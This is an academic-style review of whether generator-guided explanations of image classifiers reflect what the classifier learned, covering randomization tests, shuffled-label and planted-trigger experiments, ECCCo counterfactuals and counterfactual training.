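A network trained on random labels does learn something about images. The usual prediction that explanations of such a network should contain no information, given in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is therefore too simple. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 small photographs with random labels and then continued training it on 25,000 others. It learned the new labels faster than a network trained from scratch, whether those labels were real or random. The advantage remained after the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size. Under some other settings, the early training slowed the network down instead, which they attribute to later layers becoming too specialized.

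They trace part of the benefit to the first layer. They prove that if the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the initial weights favour no direction, the first-layer weights end up varying along the same axes as the data (the two covariance matrices share their eigenvectors). The proof relies on symmetry, because with random labels, directions differ only in how much the inputs vary along them. In experiments on real photographs, the first-layer filters also lined up with the main patterns in small image patches, whether the labels were real or random.

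This could affect any explanation that uses the classifier's gradient. If the first layer is fully connected, the gradient of a class score $f$ with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x f = \sum_k \delta_k w_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the list of weights of the layer's unit $k$, and $\delta_k$ is how strongly the score depends on that unit's total input. With random weights, the $w_k$ point in all directions equally. After training on shuffled labels they follow the axes of the data, so the gradient may too. A generator also favours the directions in which real images vary. Explanations of a shuffled-label network may therefore resemble those of a properly trained network more than explanations of a random one do. Maennel and colleagues did not make any explanations, so this remains a guess.

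It is also unclear what would count as failing the test. Suppose CaffeNet had memorized shuffled ImageNet labels. Its "table lamp" unit would respond to about 1,300 unrelated photographs, and a realistic picture of a dog might be a faithful explanation if some of those photographs showed dogs. A picture of a table lamp would be suspicious, but a generator that receives no class labels cannot use the unit's name, so it should produce a lamp only by chance. Activation maximization with such a generator would pass almost automatically if the researcher checked only for the named class.

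The test is harder for methods that also get class information from outside the target classifier, such as from a class label given to the diffusion model or from the attack-resistant helper classifier in DVCE. These methods could keep producing images of leopards however the target classifier's labels had been shuffled.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, likewise finds reports of label randomization only for feature attributions, which include heatmaps. It considers the test applicable to any kind of explanation that has a suitable similarity measure. The extra training may be one reason for the gap. According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a network takes a long time to fit shuffled labels and needs its own training settings. Explainers that train their generator with the target classifier would also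 need a new generator. The extra training can't be the whole reason, though, since Yi and colleagues retrained VGG19 on random ImageNet labels to test their heatmaps.

### Random labels with one real clue

In the closest substitute, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021, *ECINN*) gave every handwritten digit in MNIST a new random label and marked that label with a white dot in one of ten pixels in the top left corner. Only the dot's position determines the label, so a faithful counterfactual image should move the dot and leave the digit unchanged.

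Their classifier is an invertible network, which can turn its internal code back into exactly the image it came from. To move an image $x$ from class $p$ to class $q$, ECINN computes

$$\hat x = f^{-1}\big(f(x) + \alpha\,\Delta_{p,q}\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\Delta_{p,q}$ is the difference between the average codes of the two classes, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Each class contains thousands of digits of every kind, so the digits should largely cancel out in the averages and leave only the dot. In the example they show, the dot moved to the right place for each target class and the digit stayed the same. At the step size where both classes were equally likely, the dot almost disappeared.

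The classifier is its own generator in this experiment, so the results can't show whether a separate generator would add something of its own. A later comparison in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) comes closer to testing this. It ran ECINN alongside two methods that explain an ordinary convolutional network. One changes the pixels by following the classifier's gradient. The other also follows gradients, but uses an autoencoder to steer the image towards typical members of the target class.

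To detect unwanted changes, they trained one oracle classifier on the dot labels and another on the original digit labels, and measured how much each one's predictions shifted between the input and the counterfactual. ECINN did not shift the digit oracle's predictions at all. The other two methods shifted them considerably, although the digit was irrelevant to the dot labels.

The autoencoder does not fully explain the altered digits, because the plain gradient method changed them without one. The convolutional network probably responds to some digit pixels even though they are irrelevant, and both methods exploit this. The autoencoder may have contributed, since the changes it guided were about four times as large as the plain ones (47.4 against 11.6, measured as the sum of two standard pixel distances). Running it without the classifier would have helped to show how much it contributed.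 ECINN's better result may also be partly due to its different classifier.

### Training on cut-up, recoloured and blurred photographs

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether the coherent shapes, natural colours and sharp textures in their pictures came from the classifier or from the generator. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained ImageNet photographs with one alteration:

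- In one network's altered classes, they cut each photograph into quarters and put the quarters back in random order.
- In another's, they rearranged the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green.
- In the third's, they blurred the photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran activation maximization on the output units of all three networks with the same generator. Units trained on ordinary photographs often gave coherent, sharp pictures in realistic colours, while units trained on altered photographs gave cut-up objects, shifted colours or washed-out detail. They conclude that the prior is not strong enough to always generate beautiful images, and that the pictures closely reflect what the units learned.

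The design has an advantage over comparison with a random network. The ordinary and altered units belong to the same trained network and share every layer except the last, so a difference between their pictures is unlikely to come from a general loss of useful gradients. If the generator alone determined whether an object came out whole, both kinds of unit would have produced whole objects.

The result also shows that the generator can draw rearranged objects and unnatural colours, although its developers trained it only on ordinary photographs. It evidently lets the classifier move the picture in many directions, unlike the prior in the two-dimensional example.

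However, the network in this experiment had to tell whole lamps from cut-up lamps, so training favored an ordinary "lamp" unit that responded to wholeness. Standard CaffeNet has no class of cut-up lamps and could recognize a lamp from its parts in any arrangement. When the picture for its "lamp" unit shows a whole lamp, the wholeness could therefore still come from the generator. The experiment shows that the generator can pass on information about global structure when a unit has it, but not that the units supplied the structure in the pictures made for standard CaffeNet.

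The blurred classes provide the weakest evidence of the three cases. A generated picture may be blurry because the unit learned from blurred photographs, or because its gradient guided the generator poorly. Nguyen and colleagues also saw blurry pictures from networks early in training, even though those networks had learned from sharp photographs. Shuffled quarters and swapped colours are harder to explain by poor guidance.

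In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe the generator as a general "painter". They hoped it could portray whatever a network has learned, including patterns that people would not recognize. The altered photographs test only a small part of this ability, because a cut-up or recoloured lamp is still easy to recognize. If a unit responded mainly to fine, noise-like patterns, the generator might be unable to draw them and show a plausible lamp instead.

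### Separating typical views from the rest

Some units produced pictures of a complete, well-centred object, while others produced patches of fur or a bus at the edge of the picture. In a supplementary experiment with only ordinary photographs, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the units or the generator caused this difference. They took five classes with poor generated pictures (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest) and moved the photographs showing a standard view of the object into five new classes. They enlarged each of these ten classes to about 1,300 images with altered copies, then trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

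The new units produced standard views, such as a whole school bus with wheels and windows or a standing terrier. The units for the remaining photographs still produced the less orderly pictures. This is good evidence that the object's layout can come from the classifier, because the generator was the same and both sets of pictures had realistic content.

The researchers suggest that a unit gives a standard view when standard views are common in its training images. Standard views made up 2 per cent of the school bus images and 3 per cent of the tabby cats, but 31 per cent of the table lamps and 49 per cent of the bramblings (a kind of finch). The threshold can't be sharp, since the pictures for cups were poor at 18 per cent and those for joysticks were good at 19. Two per cent of about 1,300 school bus images is only 26 photographs, so the new class consisted mostly of altered copies, and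 its unit may have learned those particular buses rather than a general view of a school bus.

### Undertrained and overfitted networks

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to a CaffeNet every 10,000 iterations during training. The pictures were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy rose over roughly the first 200,000 iterations. The "swimming trunks" unit initially produced people against a blue ocean, but by about 300,000 iterations its pictures had shifted towards the clothing. This shift is more informative than the gain in sharpness. The generator stayed the same, so the shift must have come from the classifier.

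This series resembles a weight randomization test in reverse, with learning added instead of removed. The comparison is incomplete because the written results do not describe pictures from the untrained network.

They trained two further networks on only part of ImageNet, with the same number of updates as the full network. Both memorized their training images completely and did much worse on new ones:

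| Share of ImageNet used | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% | Recognizable but worse |
| 25% | 100% | 31.5% | Recognizable but worse |
| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% | Best |

Nguyen and colleagues take the recognizable pictures as evidence that the generator also works for networks unlike the well-trained one it learned from. The pictures could also mean that the generator makes poor classifiers look competent. Neither reading is certain, because the overfitted networks had still learned a lot. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives an accuracy of about 0.1 per cent, and even the weakest network was right about 200 times as often. Its training labels were also correct, so it could learn something about lamps even by memorizing pictures of them.

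A network trained on shuffled labels would have been a valuable addition to this series. The realism would probably come from the generator if images made for this network's units showed equally recognizable objects, whereas more of it would come from the classifier if they showed fragments or mixtures.

Within one network, the link between accuracy and picture quality disappeared. The pictures for the 15 classes the classifier recognized worst were as good as those for the 15 it recognized best. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low accuracies to pairs of nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". This explanation is plausible, but a user still can't infer from a good picture that the classifier recognizes that class well.

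An AlexNet trained to recognize places also gave good pictures, although the generator was trained on ImageNet. GoogLeNet and ResNet gave poorer pictures despite being more accurate. These results suggest that picture quality can drop because a network doesn't match the generator's original network, as well as because it hasn't learned enough. This complicates weight randomization in particular, because a random network differs from the original CaffeNet both in what it has learned and in how well its features fit the generator.

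In all these experiments, the researchers judged the pictures only by eye, and their choice of image-quality settings may have favoured the prior. A separate classifier trained to tell cut-up photographs from whole ones could easily have counted how many pictures from each group of units showed the alteration. Without such a count, the experiments show that the classifier influenced the pictures, but not how often or how much.

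### Planted features and total randomization

Unlike randomizing the weights, altering the training images lets the researcher make a definite prediction. The table compares what a "table lamp" unit would learn under four changes to the classifier.

| Change to the classifier | What the unit has learned | What a faithful picture should show |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Nothing | No particular content |
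| Shuffled labels | Around 1,300 unrelated photographs | Perhaps parts of those photographs |
| Cut-up training images | Rearranged lamps | A rearranged lamp |
| Forks labelled as lamps in some images | Lamps and forks | A lamp, a fork or both |

If forks appear in the pictures only after the researcher plants them in the training images, the explainer has detected something that the classifier learned. Total randomization can't provide this positive evidence, because almost any change in the picture counts as a pass, but it can reveal content that appears even when the target classifier has learned nothing. A method could pass a planted-feature test while its generator supplies most of each picture, as long as a strong signal such as a fork still appears. It could also pass a randomization test but miss the fork because its generator can't draw one.

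In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a planted-feature test on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that each of 12 triggers caused a particular misclassification. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, applied to the whole image. The other four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, including a fork that made the network output "cicada".

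They tested nine methods that synthesize or select images to reveal what triggers an answer. Two built their images directly with a generator. One of these searched over the generator's internal activations, and the other fine-tuned the generator. A third method, SNAFUE, used generated patches to search for similar patches in real photographs. For each method, 100 people looked at the resulting images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options.

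These three methods were the best on average, although a feature visualization method without a pretrained generator was also among the strongest. The generator evidently did not prevent planted features from showing up, and may have helped. But no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, where guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. None worked in general for the style triggers. The learned prior is not necessarily the cause, because the generator-based methods made patches to insert into other images, which may be a poor way to show a style that covers a whole photograph.

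An explanation that misses a planted trigger can still be correct but incomplete. Casper and colleagues relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each natural trigger. In a data set of 1.3 million, nearly 900 photographs with forks would be labelled "cicada", alongside about 1,300 ordinary cicadas. An explanation showing only a cicada would then be accurate but leave out the forks. Planted triggers also tend to create unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues point out, so ordinary flaws may be harder to find.

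Guessing is a rather lenient baseline for this test. A generator might tend to draw round, colourful shapes, so people might choose "donut" more often than chance even if the network had never learned that trigger. Repeating the survey with images made from the network before the trigger was planted would measure this bias. It would also combine the strengths of both kinds of test, because it would compare two otherwise similar networks with one known difference.

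In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) made a much smaller known change, directly to the weights. They retrained an ImageNet classifier to recognize attributes of faces and used a face generator, StyleGAN2, to visualize units near the classifier's output. Distinctive facial features often appeared both in these pictures and in pictures made without a generator, which suggests that the features came from the classifier. Other features, such as the apparent gender of the face, sometimes appeared repeatedly across runs with the generator but still seemed to be artefacts. Agreement between random seeds is therefore not enough to show that a feature comes from the classifier.

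They then reversed the sign of one unit's largest weights, increasing the number reversed from 0 to 39. Most of these changes made no meaningful difference to the picture, but a few changed it considerably. After enough reversals, the search could no longer move away from its starting point, the generator's average face. The explanation was then just the unguided baseline. Because that baseline was a realistic portrait, someone who saw only this picture could easily mistake it for the face the unit had learned to detect.

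## Comparing counterfactuals with what the classifier has learned

Without a planted feature, nobody knows in advance what a classifier has learned. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) try to find out by sampling images from the classifier and checking how close a counterfactual comes to those samples. They argue that using a separate generator shifts the task of learning what realistic data look like from the classifier to the generator.

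### Three ways to turn a 9 into a 7

Their opening example uses a small, fully connected network that classifies more than 90 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. They took a 9 that the network recognized and made three counterfactuals for the class 7. The first came from a plain gradient search that penalizes distance from the original, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, and was almost indistinguishable from the 9. The second came from a method by Schut and colleagues that changes a few pixels at a time to make the classifier more certain, and looked like an adversarial example. The third came from REVISE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, and looked much more like a 7.

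The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so checking whether the decision flipped cannot distinguish them. In his dissertation, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) warns that a method like REVISE can "whitewash" an untrustworthy classifier. Someone who saw only the third image would conclude that the network had learned a sensible representation of a 7, when it also classifies a barely altered 9 as a 7.

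The network classifies all three pictures as a 7, so the example doesn't prove that the third is wrong. The example also doesn't show which picture best represents the images that this network associates with a 7. Finding out requires some way of getting such images out of the network.

### Sampling images from a classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues define the two properties in parallel. For a target class $y^+$, a counterfactual $x'$ is

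$$\text{plausible if } x' \sim p(x \mid y^+), \qquad \text{faithful if } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y^+).$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of inputs in the target class, and $p_\theta$ is the distribution that the classifier with weights $\theta$ has learned for that class.

An ordinary classifier only computes class scores, so the researchers derive the density $p_\theta$ by treating the classifier as an energy-based model. Such a model describes a distribution by assigning low energy to likely inputs. The researchers set the energy to $E_\theta(x \mid y) = -f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class $y$ before the scores are converted to probabilities. The density is then proportional to $\exp(f_y(x))$, so inputs with high raw scores for a class count as likely for that class.

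They draw samples by Langevin dynamics. The procedure starts from random noise and repeats the update

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\, \nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon\, r_j ,$$

where $r_j$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient moves the input towards lower energy, and the noise keeps the samples from all collecting at the lowest point. With infinitely many tiny steps, the samples would follow $p_\theta$ exactly.

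In practice, the researchers choose the step size and the noise separately, as is common in this field. They multiply the gradient by 1 and use noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas the formula gives about 1.41 for that step size. Reducing the noise this much is roughly equivalent to multiplying every raw score by 20,000 before sampling. The samples therefore show the highest-scoring inputs that 500 steps can reach, and give little information about how widely the distribution spreads.

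Two scores follow from the definitions. *Implausibility* is the average distance from the counterfactual to real training examples of the target class. *Unfaithfulness* is the average distance to the sampled inputs $\hat x_i$:

$$\mathrm{unfaith}(x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{dist}(x', \hat x_i).$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. The distance is Euclidean for tables of numbers and structural dissimilarity for images. For real-world data, the researchers drew ten samples for each counterfactual. The unfaithfulness score is based on the target classifier's weights, whereas oracle target accuracy relies on other classifiers to detect the target class.

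### A search without a generator

Their method, ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), changes the input directly by gradient descent on

$$\ell\big(f(x'), y^+\big) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{dist}(x', x) + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are the same as in the plain search from the original $x$. The third term lowers the energy of the counterfactual. This requires no Langevin samples because the energy is the negative raw score.

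Both the first term and the energy term raise the target score, but the first weakens as the target probability rises. It is the usual classification loss, which depends on the target score's lead over the other classes. Its slope with respect to the target score is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the target probability, so at $p = 0.99$ its strength is only 0.01. The energy term's strength stays constant at $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. ECCCo therefore continues well past the point where the classifier assigns the target class a high probability, and the researchers report that it sometimes overshoots.

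The last term, $\Omega$, comes from conformal prediction. The researchers run the classifier on held-out examples and record how much probability it gives to the correct labels. They use these probabilities to set a threshold, and for any new input they list every label whose probability exceeds it. An ambiguous input has a long list, so $\Omega$ penalizes a smooth version of the list's length.

A variant, ECCCo+, searches among combinations of the data's principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) and keeps as many components as REVISE's autoencoder has numbers in its code. The researchers describe this as a mild intervention, but it is still a simple linear generator fitted to the data, so ECCCo+ brings back some knowledge of the data from outside the classifier.

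### REVISE and ECCCo on different classifiers

The experiments cover three artificial data sets, three tables of financial or housing data, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Some classifiers are ordinary networks, alone or in ensembles of five. Others are joint energy models (JEMs), whose training also lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of generated ones. For each data set, classifier and method, the researchers explained 100 randomly chosen inputs per run, with 50 runs for tables and 10 for images.

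The table lists unfaithfulness first and implausibility second. Give Me Some Credit is a data set for predicting financial distress, and LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.

| Data and classifier | Plain search | REVISE | ECCCo | ECCCo+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing, ordinary ensemble | 4.04 / 1.13 | 3.96 / 0.58 | 3.69 / 1.94 | 3.88 / 1.20 |
| California Housing, JEM ensemble | 1.71 / 0.99 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 1.40 / 0.69 | 1.28 / 0.60 |
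| Give Me Some Credit, ordinary ensemble | 4.10 / 0.95 | 4.09 / 0.63 | 3.84 / 2.13 | 3.79 / 1.81 |
| Give Me Some Credit, JEM ensemble | 1.31 / 0.95 | 1.01 / 0.63 | 1.20 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.70 |
| MNIST, ordinary network | 0.247 / 0.344 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.243 / 0.420 | 0.246 / 0.306 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.249 / 0.335 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.248 / 0.387 | 0.248 / 0.310 |

REVISE's implausibility scores hardly change when a JEM ensemble replaces an ordinary one (0.58 and 0.59 for housing, 0.63 twice for credit, and 0.301 twice for MNIST), while ECCCo's fall from 1.94 to 0.69 and from 2.13 to 0.78. A user could therefore learn from ECCCo's counterfactuals that the ordinary ensembles have not learned well what realistic data looks like, but REVISE's counterfactuals would look equally realistic for both kinds of ensemble. The theorems about strict density constraints predict something similar for accurate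 classifiers, though these classifiers make many errors.

The difference wouldn't show up in accuracy either. The ordinary ensembles classified 88 per cent of the housing data and 75 per cent of the credit data correctly, slightly more than the JEM ensembles (86 and 74 per cent). The JEM ensembles are stronger only in that they also learned what realistic inputs look like.

On the ordinary ensembles, ECCCo is slightly more faithful than REVISE by this measure. For housing, ECCCo reduces unfaithfulness by about 9 per cent compared with the plain search, but increases implausibility by about 70 per cent. REVISE reduces unfaithfulness by 2 per cent. On the JEM ensembles, the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility nearly disappears. REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo on housing, more faithful on credit, and more plausible on both. A generator-guided explanation can evidently score well for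 faithfulness if the classifier has learned a distribution close to the real one.

The images support the argument less well. All the MNIST unfaithfulness scores in the table lie between 0.243 and 0.249. Some differ by more than two standard deviations because the averages barely vary between runs, but a difference of about 2 per cent is too small for us to infer much about what the pictures show.

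Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations for the data. But on MNIST, ECCCo's counterfactuals were least plausible for the JEMs (implausibility of 0.45 to 0.46), which should have been the best cases because of their training. ECCCo+ scored 0.30 or 0.31 for all five classifiers, so its scores varied almost as little as those of REVISE. Principal components seem to be enough of a learned prior to determine how realistic a digit looks by this measure.

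### What the unfaithfulness score measures

Class probabilities do not determine the energy of an ordinary classifier. Suppose we add 100 to all ten raw scores of a digit classifier whenever the top left pixel is white. The probabilities depend only on differences between the scores, so they do not change. But the density $\exp(f_y(x))$ of images with a white top left pixel grows by a factor of $e^{100}$. Nearly all samples for every class should now have that pixel white, and a counterfactual without it would count as less faithful, even though the pixel has no effect on any decision.

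Ordinary training doesn't control such shifts, because its loss depends only on the probabilities. In many common architectures, the raw score can also grow without limit as the input values grow, and then the density exists only if the range of inputs is restricted. An untrained network also has an energy function, so a counterfactual can be "faithful" to a classifier that has learned nothing.

The energy still comes from the trained weights, and it is reasonable to think that a high target score usually reflects features of the class. Even so, the samples mix what the classifier uses for its decisions with incidental effects of training. The measure has the firmest basis for JEMs, whose training controls the energy of real inputs, and the weakest for ordinary classifiers, which researchers most often want to explain.

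An explanation can also score well without any influence from the classifier. If a classifier's samples closely resemble real data, a randomly chosen training example of the target class would probably score well. This may partly explain REVISE's good results on the JEM ensembles. Scoring such random examples would be an easy control to run, comparable to the unguided baseline in a randomization test. We would also need the average distance between the Langevin samples themselves to tell whether 3.69 is close.

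Averaging distances can also make a point unlike any member of a class count as more plausible than all of them. Suppose a class consists of four examples at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The empty centre has an average distance of 0.71 to them, while each example has an average distance of 0.85 (counting its distance to itself as zero). Something similar may have happened on MNIST, where REVISE had better scores than ECCCo+, although the researchers found the ECCCo+ images visually much better. They add that REVISE produced better images with larger optimization steps, and that its autoencoder reconstructed digits well.

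ECCCo has a built-in advantage on the unfaithfulness score because it lowers the same energy that the sampler lowers. Altmeyer concedes this bias in the dissertation, but replies that other methods also target particular metrics and that the important finding is that ECCCo can achieve plausibility as well. He also acknowledges that the comparison did not test the rankings for statistical significance as rigorously as his earlier work did.

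Despite this advantage, ECCCo does not always score better than REVISE. On an artificial data set of concentric circles, with a JEM as the classifier, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 0.69 and REVISE's was 0.32. REVISE also scored better for three of the four classifiers on German Credit, a small set of loan data. The scores are averages that include failed searches, which were common for REVISE on both data sets.

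An early variant of ECCCo, which penalized the distance to the Langevin samples directly, had an unfaithfulness of 0.10 on MNIST, when every other method scored about 0.25. The researchers probably computed the score differently for this variant, so the 0.10 is not comparable with the other figures and does not show how far a method can exploit the score. On the housing and credit data, the variant kept its low scores even with the penalty switched off. Its counterfactuals then matched those of ECCCo without the energy term in plausibility, cost and certainty, yet for the ordinary housing ensemble their unfaithfulness was 1.24, compared with 4.05 for ECCCo without the energy term.

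### When users need a realistic answer

The best argument for using a generator is that many users do not want to study the classifier. Joshi and colleagues designed REVISE for people whom a model has turned down, such as loan applicants. If REVISE proposes a realistic change and the classifier accepts it, the advice is correct, and it doesn't matter to the applicant whether the realism came from the classifier or an autoencoder. A barely changed application that the classifier accepts would reflect the classifier's weaknesses more faithfully, but it would be useless as advice.

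Realistic advice may benefit lenders too. Altmeyer simulated what happens when many people follow the recommendations and the lender keeps retraining its classifier on the results. When the recommended changes were as small as possible, classifiers tended to get worse, and a bank could expect to take on more credit risk. Methods designed to give plausible recommendations, including REVISE, tended to cause less damage. The simulations describe a worst case, because they assume that everyone follows the advice exactly and no new applicants arrive. They also suggest that a generator is not essential, because the simplest remedy was to continue each search until the classifier was highly confident.

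However, realistic changes are not always achievable. REVISE often failed to flip the decision. It succeeded for 74 per cent of inputs with the ordinary housing ensemble, 39 per cent on German Credit, and only 10 to 16 per cent on Fashion MNIST, where ECCCo succeeded for more than 90 per cent. The main comparison of the methods leaves out these failures. REVISE also made larger changes. For the ordinary housing ensemble, it changed the inputs by a total of 5.42 on average, compared with 4.77 for ECCCo and 1.05 for the plain search.

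Altmeyer accepts plausible but unfaithful advice as a short-term solution at best, and recommends that explanations be "faithful first, plausible second". That order suits an auditor, who needs to know about the barely altered 9. It seems too strict for the rejected applicant if the bank has checked the advice against the real classifier and presents it as one way to get a loan, not as a description of how the classifier works. The auditor and the applicant need different counterfactuals, and a bank could produce both.

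### Changing the classifier instead of the explanation

If an ordinary classifier's faithful counterfactuals are unrealistic, one can also try to improve the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, do this by generating counterfactuals during training. In each round, they take some training examples, choose a random target class for each and run a gradient search. They then update the weights to reduce

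$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{div}} \big( E_\theta(x^+ \mid y^+) - E_\theta(x'_{\text{CE}} \mid y^+) \big) + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x'_{\text{AE}}), y\big),$$

plus a term that keeps the energies from becoming too large. The second term lowers the energy of a real example $x^+$ of the target class and raises that of the finished counterfactual $x'_{\text{CE}}$. Unrealistic counterfactuals thus become less likely under the classifier's own distribution, and the effect fades as they come to resemble real data. The third term reuses an early stage of the search, $x'_{\text{AE}}$, where the input has changed only slightly, to teach the classifier to keep the original label.

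The new paper drops the conformal penalty, arguing that faithfulness depends mainly on the energy term, whereas the 2023 paper gave reducing uncertainty an important role. The earlier results already supported this change. Removing the penalty moved ECCCo's unfaithfulness on the housing data only from 3.69 to 3.70 for the ordinary ensemble and from 1.40 to 1.39 for the JEM ensemble. The new paper also adds a second implausibility score, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with a set of real examples. In theory it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the empty centre of the square would no longer get the best score.

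The researchers compared ordinary and counterfactual training on nine data sets, using the same network architecture for both. With counterfactual training, the average distance to real examples fell by about 11 per cent on both California Housing and Give Me Some Credit, and the new score fell by 63 and 25 per cent respectively. On MNIST, the distance fell by 6 per cent, but the new score rose by 70 per cent with a standard error of 218 percentage points, so the effect on that score is unknown. The sample digits look more recognizable after counterfactual training.

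The explanation method and the architecture stayed the same, so the improvements on the tabular data must come from what the classifiers learned. This is stronger evidence than ECCCo's unfaithfulness scores that the method responds to the classifier. The researchers also tried generating the training counterfactuals with REVISE and the plain search, but training with ECCCo generally made the later counterfactuals more plausible. They argue that a classifier can't learn much from explanations that depend largely on a separate autoencoder, as they believe REVISE's do. The result fits this argument, but they also used ECCCo to generate the test counterfactuals, which may have favoured classifiers trained with it.

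Counterfactual training can also make some changes more achievable without using a generator. The researchers held a feature such as age fixed during the search and left it out of the energy comparison, so that the classifier would learn to rely on other features. With age fixed, the change needed to flip a decision shrank by 44 per cent on the housing data and 66 per cent on Give Me Some Credit, but grew by 18 per cent on another credit dataset. It also grew by 35 per cent on MNIST, where they fixed the top and bottom five rows of pixels.

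## Does the randomization test measure faithfulness?

Altmeyer and colleagues scored explanations against an estimate of what a classifier had learned. A randomization test doesn't need this estimate, because the researcher only removes the learning and checks whether the explanation changes. Critics object that the size of this change is a poor measure of faithfulness, and some point out that even a faithful explanation may change only a little. Nearly all their evidence comes from heatmaps made without a generator, so applying it to generated images takes some inference.

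### What survives randomization

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of judging heatmap methods, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One was the cascading randomization test. The other replaced the 30 regions that a heatmap ranked highest with blurred copies, one by one, and measured how far the class probability fell. The two tests disagreed sharply about guided backpropagation, which did worse than three gradient-based methods in the randomization test but better than all three in the blurring test. There was a similar conflict over layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels.

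Binder and colleagues trace part of the conflict between the randomization test and faithfulness to the order of randomization. The cascade starts at the output, so the layers near the input keep their trained weights for most of the test. If $\phi(x)$ is what those layers compute and $g$ is the function computed by the random layers above them, the class score is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of grass, the score cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful heatmap therefore has to leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a VGG-16 network, up to layer 12, and randomized the rest, the LRP maps still marked the outlines of a fish and a golf ball and still ignored the grass and the surface of a lake.

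Strong responses also tend to survive. Suppose every activation in a set $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in a set $X_S$, and the next layer receives random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution to a unit, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}} \right),$$

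where $|X_L|$ and $|X_S|$ are the sizes of the two sets. For $K = 10$, this is about 3 per cent if the sets are equally large and about 9 per cent if there are nine times as many small activations. The regions that excite the last trained layer will therefore usually keep their influence on the output.

ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections copy activations past a layer and add them back in afterwards. After Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the output of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map hardly changed. That small change was appropriate, because the network was still making similar predictions.

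All of this concerns partial randomization. Once every layer is random, $\phi$ has lost its training too, but even a fully random network passes on a great deal of information about its input. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, recorded the activations $F^l(x_0)$ of a photograph $x_0$ at layer $l$, then started from white noise and searched for an image with the same activations:

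$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; \lVert F^l(x) - F^l(x_0) \rVert^2 .$$

They recovered photographs better from a VGG-19 with random weights than from the trained version, and the difference was greatest in the deep layers. From the fifth pooling layer, they could rarely recover even the contours with the trained network. For each layer of the main random network, they drew several sets of weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey, so the network was not purely random. But in the example where they also tried purely random weights, these also gave better reconstructions than the trained network. A likely reason is that training makes a classifier discard details that don't affect the class, and a random network has had no such training.

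Despite the paper's title, this method uses no separately trained generator, and the recovered content comes from the photograph whose activations the search tries to match. Random weights can preserve a monkey only if the photograph contains one. This limits how far the objection can excuse a generator-guided explanation. A counterfactual image may well keep the layout of its photograph under a random classifier. But activation maximization has no photograph to preserve, so if it produces a recognizable leopard for a fully random network, the leopard must come from the generator or some other trained component.

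He and colleagues' result may also help explain why the photographs in *Feature Accentuation* eventually stopped changing. That method keeps the image close to the original by comparing activations inside the target network. The comparison would still work after randomization, but the term that pushes the image towards a class would no longer push in a coherent direction.

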